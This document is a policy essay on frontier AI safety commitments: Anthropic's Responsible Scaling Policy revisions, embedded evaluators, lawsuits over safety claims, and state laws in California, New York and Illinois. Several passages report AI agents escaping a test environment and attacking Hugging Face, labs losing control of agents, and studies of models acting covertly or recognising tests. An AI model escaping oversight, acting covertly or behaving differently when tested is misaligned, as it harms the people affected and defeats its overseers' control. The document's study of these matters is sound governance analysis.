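Anthropic met its main commitment of this period by activating ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold that required them. It later described the cost as reasonable.

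Anthropic missed or weakened smaller commitments when they became inconvenient. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The new version of its policy, published at the same time, extended the limit to six months. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and an amended footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

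Anthropic called this a minor revision and said the longer interval was meant to avoid rushed tests. Both changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic could make them on its own, whereas H&R Block could not have rewritten the dated edition of WCAG named in its consent decree.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version no longer implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to security strong enough to stop states from stealing its model weights, and instead recommended such security for the whole industry. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

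Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had appeared by the time they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness.
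- A single company might be unable to meet the higher levels. The research organisation RAND had called the strictest security standard "currently not possible".

These stem from a collective action problem. If Anthropic paused for six months and its rivals did not, the world would face much the same danger, and Anthropic would have less influence over it. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

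The timing of one change supports that concern. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic also published a report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the day of its statement, so it had not ignored the risk. But the remaining threshold for AI research was much higher, since a model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

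### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress. The goals are explicitly not hard commitments. By early April the company had met two of them: launching ambitious research projects on security and completing an internal report on data retention.

It also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In them, Anthropic estimates the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead. If it justifies a decision partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, must approve the report.

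External review was initially required only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. To count as highly capable, a model had to be able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields.

GovAI's reviewers began with a negative view of the new policy and ended with a more positive one. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting a danger in a report attracts less attention than breaking a promise to pause. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. Some people had lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the pause was unconditional. The reviewers also argued that if Anthropic faced a collective action problem, it should have pushed harder for regulation.

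GovAI's main argument for changing the promise openly was that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used an exception for rivals' conduct, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own model added. This argument is persuasive about honesty but less so about incentives. A Risk Report may still rely on the claim that the added risk is small, so the temptation remains, although the board and the Trust now have to approve the result.

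Three more versions followed within about three months. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the new research threshold after readers pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic confirmed that it meant capabilities, and also stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 slightly strengthened outside oversight by letting the Trust request an external review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

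### What happens if a rival is less careful

The exception for rivals' conduct predated version 3.0. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made the exception much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would also press the US government to act. According to GovAI, the clause was in a footnote, which may be why many readers missed it.

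Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals had none. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker ones and adds more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, as long as the cost is comparable.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a similar clause with more conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's release, which is a public event, whereas a forecast could trigger the clause in Anthropic's second version.

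Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was the loosest of these. It said the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones, and it set out no procedure for deciding this.

All these clauses leave the decision to the company that would benefit from it. Accessibility law has no equivalent, so Domino's could not have defended its website by showing that another pizza chain's was less accessible.

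### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators might reduce the reliance on self-reporting. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of evaluators continuous access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

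The companies then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication to protect trade secrets. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators. Another source pointed out that information a company considers a trade secret may be what a reader needs to judge a risk.

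Two days after that report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first terms. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consultancy Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both firms said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

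OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their terms. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour (conduct the developer did not intend) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

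Under a further restriction, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that access limited to selected projects falls short of Altman's promise.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers one of them and was written under older terms than the October agreement. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. After feedback from Anthropic, they made minor changes but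 kept all their conclusions.

The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) under review set out the company's argument as eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic also listed ways it might be wrong. Its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, or they might recognise tests more often, in which case good behaviour in a test would prove less.

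METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much wider access. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

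Because of redactions, outsiders still have to rely on METR's word. In November a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions in a related METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. White (2026), writing for Anthropic on 4 December, refused to give the committee the full text because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

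*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR is too small and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Its November finding about the early-warning threshold suggests that these ties have not made it uncritical. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can only publish, whereas a magistrate judge had the power to enforce the settlement when the National Federation of the Blind monitored Target's website.

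Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors need a claim they can check, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about safety. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Better access to a company doesn't by itself provide standardised claims or a way to measure this.

### Does cost explain which pledges lasted?

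Whether companies kept a pledge depended in large part on how much it demanded of them. All sixteen White House signatories reported their models' capabilities, which also helped advertise the models. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had the resources to maintain, and turned the security measures it could not achieve alone into a recommendation. It dropped its pledge to pause, which would probably have been the most burdensome to keep.

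A company can also easily keep a promise to pause at some future threshold while that threshold is years away. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month the standard took effect, and dropped the research threshold when the company could barely rule out having reached it. These changes may have an innocent explanation, since a company learns most about a rule when it first has to apply it. Either way, if a pledge has lasted for years without being tested, that is weak evidence that the company will keep it.

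But companies also broke promises that were easy to keep. A bug bounty is a small expense for Apple or Nvidia, and Google could have published its Gemini document on the day of release. The likelier reason for these failures is that nobody had the job of asking companies to do what they had promised. The British monitors of public websites got 55% of reported faults fixed, largely by writing letters and checking again, but the White House commitments had no comparable monitoring.

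Companies have also taken safety steps that no pledge clearly required. Cotra notes that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety, after a series of incidents involving misaligned models. Anthropic did this seven months after it dropped its commitment to pause. A company that slows down by choice can reverse that decision, and without a stated threshold an outsider would have no grounds for calling the reversal a breach.

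## Suing over the promise itself: deception, false claims and negligence

No law required AI companies to make their early safety pledges, but general laws against deception, fraud and negligence can still apply to a company that breaks one. A federal agency and a blind camper used such laws against companies that had wrongly claimed to meet WCAG, the web accessibility guidelines. By late 2026, at least eleven American states had sued OpenAI, partly over what it had told the public about safety.

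### Deception: the accessiBe case

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, a representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, but state attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

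The company accessiBe sells an overlay called accessWidget. According to the law firm Fredrikson, accessiBe's advertising offered every business "ADA and WCAG compliance in 48 hours" for $490 a year. In January 2025 the FTC alleged that the product had not made all its customers' sites compliant, and that accessiBe had presented articles by people connected with it as independent reviews. The WCAG claim was a representation that was false for any site where the widget left menus or images unusable, and it was material because customers were paying for compliance.

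accessiBe settled for $1 million, the price of about 2,040 one-year subscriptions. Under the final order, which the FTC approved in April 2025, it may not claim that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant unless it has the evidence. Each violation of such an order can cost up to $51,744.

No court ruled on the FTC's allegations, and the order does not require accessiBe to make any website accessible, since the company can comply by changing its advertising. But the FTC used WCAG, a voluntary text, to test whether a statement was true. It could do this because WCAG is precise enough that a claim of compliance can be shown to be false. A claim that the widget made sites "more inclusive" would have been much harder to disprove.

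### False claims: Bashin v. Conduent

In January 2015 California's parks department invited bids for a website for reserving campsites. Perkins Coie's *Web Accessibility Suit Alleging False Claims Act Violations Survives in California Court* (2019) reports that the winning bidder, now part of the contractor Conduent, promised to follow Section 508 and WCAG. The contract was worth $66 million, according to Relman Colfax, the law firm that later sued over it. The site opened in August 2017, and Bryan Bashin, a blind camper, tried repeatedly to use it with his screen reader and failed.

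Bashin sued under the California False Claims Act, which lets a private person who has evidence of fraud against the state sue on the state's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The plaintiff need not work for the company, although people call the act a whistleblower law. Bashin had to show that Conduent had requested payment on false grounds, that it knew this or recklessly ignored it, and that the falsehood mattered to the state's decision to pay. He alleged that Conduent had sent sixteen payment requests by December 2018, each certifying that the site met the contract's accessibility terms. He asked for three times the state's losses plus $11,000 per false claim, or $176,000 for all sixteen requests. He also sued under the Unruh Act for his own exclusion from the site.

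Conduent asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Brad Seligman refused in the Alameda County Superior Court's *Demurrer to Complaint Overruled* (2019). At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Seligman decided only that Bashin's account, if he could prove it, would amount to a false claim. He did not decide whether the site was inaccessible or what Conduent knew. LexBlog reports that Bashin's lawyers believed this was the first time a disability rights plaintiff had used a state false claims law this way.

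The two sides settled in October 2023. Their mediator was S. James Otero, by then retired, who as a judge had dismissed the Domino's case in 2017. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release of Claims* (2023), the companies denied breaking any law and agreed to pay $2.05 million:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| False claims: the state's share | $162,500 |
| False claims: Bashin's share | $87,500 |
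| Bashin's Unruh Act claims and all legal fees | $1,750,000 |
| Accessibility audit of the site | $50,000 |

The false claims payment was about 0.4% of the contract's value, but the agreement also required Conduent's subcontractor to fix the website faults that the audit found.

An AI developer could face a claim like the one against Conduent if it sold a model to a state agency and certified that it followed its own safety framework, knowing that it did not. A promise in the contract would support the claim better than one on the company's website, because the promise must have mattered to the agency's decision to pay. Nobody appears to have brought such a case over an AI safety framework. One obstacle is evidence, because a skipped safety test is visible mainly to the developer's employees and any evaluators it lets in, whereas Bashin discovered the fault with his own screen reader.

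### Negligence and industry custom

Negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, whether or not they have promised to. Courts decide what is reasonable partly by looking at what others in the same business do.

The classic American case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radio receivers missed the weather reports and lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could argue that it had followed industry custom. Judge Learned Hand held it liable anyway. He reasoned that custom is evidence of reasonable care but that courts set the standard, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

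*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that the same reasoning could apply to AI developers. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, and AI companies have begun to develop such practices. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* argues that once companies consistently do what they pledged to do, plaintiffs can cite it as best practice. They could cite it even against a developer that never signed a pledge, which deception law does not allow.

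A company is usually not liable for harm that it could not foresee, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that when AI companies publish warnings acknowledging serious misuse, it becomes easier to call that misuse foreseeable. In one of their hypothetical cases, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages machines around the world. Something close to this has since happened. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

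But custom depends on what companies do, not on what they publish. Many frameworks provide for a pause, but Anthropic never paused under its own, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that pausing is customary. A plaintiff could more easily show that testing for dangerous capabilities is. A judge could also follow Hand and require a precaution that no company takes, but a plaintiff can't count on that.

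Negligence suits have other limits, which lead van der Merwe and colleagues to give them a secondary role behind regulation. The victim must trace the injury to something the developer did. Cases can take years, and most settle before a court clarifies the law. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a suit gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would exceed its assets. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should be central because it directly addresses the main policy problem. His argument is strongest for harms a company could pay for. For the largest dangers in the safety frameworks, the objection that companies couldn't pay seems decisive unless the law adds something like compulsory insurance.

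### Is "we will pause if" a statement of fact?

Ordinary fraud law treats a promise about the future differently from a claim about the present. A broken promise counts as a lie only if the speaker never meant to keep it, so a plaintiff who sued over Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause would have to prove what the company intended in 2023.

The FTC has taken a broader view in privacy cases. Since the late 1990s it has treated a company's privacy policy as a description of how the company behaves, and has sued when the behaviour didn't match. Under that approach, the pledge "we will pause if our safeguards fall behind" would become false if the safeguards fell behind and the company didn't pause but kept publishing the pledge. Anthropic removed the pledge before anyone had shown that this had happened.

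Statements about current practice are easier to sue over. A claim such as "We monitor our tests constantly" is true or false on the day a company publishes it, and the company's own logs can prove which.

The FTC does not have to show that a customer read the statement and acted on it, but the statement must be material, meaning likely to affect a customer's decision. Someone who wants a chatbot to plan a holiday probably never opens a safety framework, but a hospital or a bank might ask about one before signing a contract. The people with most to lose from an AI-assisted biological attack may not be customers at all. In California, a private plaintiff who sues for deception under the state's Unfair Competition Law must generally have lost money or property by relying on the statement. The attorney general need not show this, so the state is a much more likely plaintiff.

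**Does a right to revise defeat the claim?** Safety frameworks normally allow for revision, so readers know that the text may change. That is a good answer to a complaint about an announced change, such as Anthropic's longer interval between tests, but it does not excuse a breach of the version in force. Anthropic disclosed that it had missed its old testing deadline. If it had instead said that it had fully complied, that statement would have been untrue regardless of the revision clause.

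Vague wording may protect a company better than a revision clause. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". accessiBe could not argue that WCAG was ambiguous. Ambiguity is not a complete defence to deception, because under FTC policy a claim with two reasonable meanings can mislead if one of them is false. But a court would first have to decide how a reasonable customer reads a technical document whose meaning even specialists dispute.

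### The lawsuits of 2026

Several suits now cite what AI companies have said about safety, or how they have handled it.

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff | Defendant | Main claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, public nuisance |
| October | Eight states | OpenAI | Consumer protection and common law claims |
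| October | Texas | OpenAI and Altman | Deceptive trade practices |
| November | Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Unfair competition |
| November | California | OpenAI | Unfair competition, public nuisance |

None of them appears to have produced a ruling on whether a safety statement was deceptive.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users, according to Fortune (2026). According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the complaint alleges OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week and Altman overruled safety staff who wanted longer. A private plaintiff makes the same allegation in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

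Florida also alleges that OpenAI gave safety work 1 to 2% of its computing power instead of a promised 20%, according to *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well*, an article on Tokenfeed, a minor site. If the article is right, the computing pledge is the most testable one in any of these suits, because a company's records should show how it used its computers. OpenAI could still dispute what the 20% was a share of.

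The October suits are mostly about ChatGPT as a consumer product. The eight states allege that OpenAI marketed it as safe and suitable for teenagers. *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026) lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. OpenAI answered that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them, according to *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Fortune, 2026). Texas wants up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert who would have to approve new models, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). That expert would have much more power than the outside consultant in the H&R Block decree, who could not stop the company from offering its product.

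California's suit comes closest to the subject of the frontier safety pledges. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch.

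In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The allegations are well chosen because they concern OpenAI's practices at the time. Bonta therefore need not prove that OpenAI secretly intended to break a promise, and OpenAI cannot defend itself by citing a right to revise the policy. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public nuisance claim would survive even if the court found no deception, because it depends on the danger OpenAI created and not on anything it said.

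Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the same escape and later incidents involving other companies. The nonprofits, which include the consumer group Public Citizen, are private plaintiffs, so they must show a loss of their own. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can do this by showing it diverted staff time to counter the practice it is challenging.

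### The incentive to promise less

Deception law applies to companies that fail to keep a promise, so a company can avoid it by promising nothing. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to replace "we will" with "we aim to", which is similar to Bank of America's "best efforts" wording. The goals in Anthropic's current roadmap would be harder to sue over than its old pledge to pause, although there is no evidence that fear of lawsuits caused the change.

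Negligence law creates a different problem, because a company's own safety research can give plaintiffs evidence against it that they would not otherwise have. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, plaintiffs sued OpenAI over the alleged shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that they allege that an internal team judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled it.

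Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers this effect serious because society depends on developers to discover new risks. He still defends negligence as the best basis for AI liability, and suggests that when a model does something closely resembling a crime, a jury should be able to hear the case without further proof of carelessness. Plaintiffs would then rely less on a company's internal documents, but companies would still have an incentive not to create them. Van der Merwe and colleagues propose that legislatures require developers to investigate and document risks, or count such work as evidence of reasonable care. A company legally required to publish its safety practices can still word them cautiously, but it can no longer avoid liability by saying nothing.

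## California, New York and Illinois turn safety frameworks into legal duties

By July 2026, three American states had passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois begin in January 2028. In all three states, each company still writes its own framework, so its legal duties depend largely on what it chooses to promise.

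### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's first attempt, SB 1047, also written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have left companies much less discretion. The bill went much further than the EU's AI Act, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. It included a "kill switch" provision for shutting down a dangerous model and its copies. According to Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation*, companies that rent out computing power would have had to check the identity and purpose of customers who wanted large amounts of it for AI training, and a new Frontier Model Division would have overseen the rules.

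Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But he agreed that the state needed rules. In his veto message, quoted by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that the consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable".

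He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report outlined an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own risk management and the government checks what they disclose. Wiener amended his existing bill, SB 53, to put this approach into law. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the result "very light-touch".

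Before passing the bill, legislators cut back its "verify" half by removing a requirement to hire outside evaluators that had been added in July 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the bill. SB 53 also applies only to very large models, the same limitation Newsom gave as his reason for the veto.

### Who SB 53 covers

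The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), so a model with a trillion parameters would pass the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

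Companies rarely publish their computing totals, so outsiders have to estimate who is covered. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put only three models above the threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of covered companies at five to eight, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but suggests that no existing model had reached the threshold. A company can be covered before any of its models reaches the threshold, because the law's definition includes developers that have begun training a model they intend to take past it.

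The law covers "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

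### What a large developer has to do

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include how it sets and tests its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of models it uses internally. In the law's preamble, the legislature recognised that the major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks "an industry best practice". The duty to comply made the frameworks binding, so the state can now sue a company that breaks its own.

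The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This definition makes it harder to argue that a release was only experimental, as Google did about the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

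Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary of the incidents.

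SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. The ban does not mention consumers, so the state probably does not have to show, as the Federal Trade Commission must in a deception case, that a statement would have influenced anyone's purchase. But SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, which federal deception law does not.

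### Who can sue

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that releases a model without the basic report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

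SB 53 gives a private right to sue only to employees who report a danger or a violation, and only if the company silences or punishes them. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the burden of proof shifts to the company, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

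These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer on the billing team who discovers that a colleague skipped a safety test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who report legal violations, so "illusion" is perhaps too strong. But a framework is enforceable only if somebody outside the company learns of a breach, and protecting more employees would have made that more likely.

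### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, and an amendment in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. CSIS reports that the final text omits the ban, along with the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier versions.

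Some changes broadened the New York law. An earlier version covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that this condition was removed.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. He said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). An earlier version of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*) repeats several of California's ten framework subjects word for word. The table is based on a comparison in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

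| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

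Illinois differs mainly in requiring an audit. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor to judge whether it has substantially complied with the law. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. A consultancy such as Accenture, which plans to invest heavily in its partnership with Anthropic, might not qualify as Anthropic's auditor. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

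Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify as auditors at first, since financial auditors don't know enough about AI safety and many AI safety researchers have no experience of formal audits. CSIS worries that the penalties auditors can face will discourage researchers from taking on the work. Auditors also measure a company against its own framework, so an audit can show that the company broke its commitments but can do little if those commitments are weak.

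Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because they are so similar. A developer is unlikely to build a separate, less safe model for states without such a law, such as Ohio. CSIS suggests that the final SB 53 had a "lock-in effect": once California had settled on a version that the industry could accept, legislators in other states moved towards it and dropped their more controversial ideas.

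### A standard that the company writes for itself

If a company's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, releasing a model without that test breaks the law. But the same release is legal if the company first changes "will" to "may" and publishes the change, with a reason, within 30 days. Because the company can publish after the release, an attorney general would have to work out which version was in force on the day. The company does have some reason to publish promptly, since leaving the old promise online as though it still applied could count as a misleading statement.

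SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A company must describe its approach to each of the ten subjects, but it can comply even if that approach is poor. India's Supreme Court struck down accessibility rules because they amounted to "a ceiling without a floor". In that case the government had failed to do what Parliament told it to do, whereas California's legislature deliberately left out a minimum.

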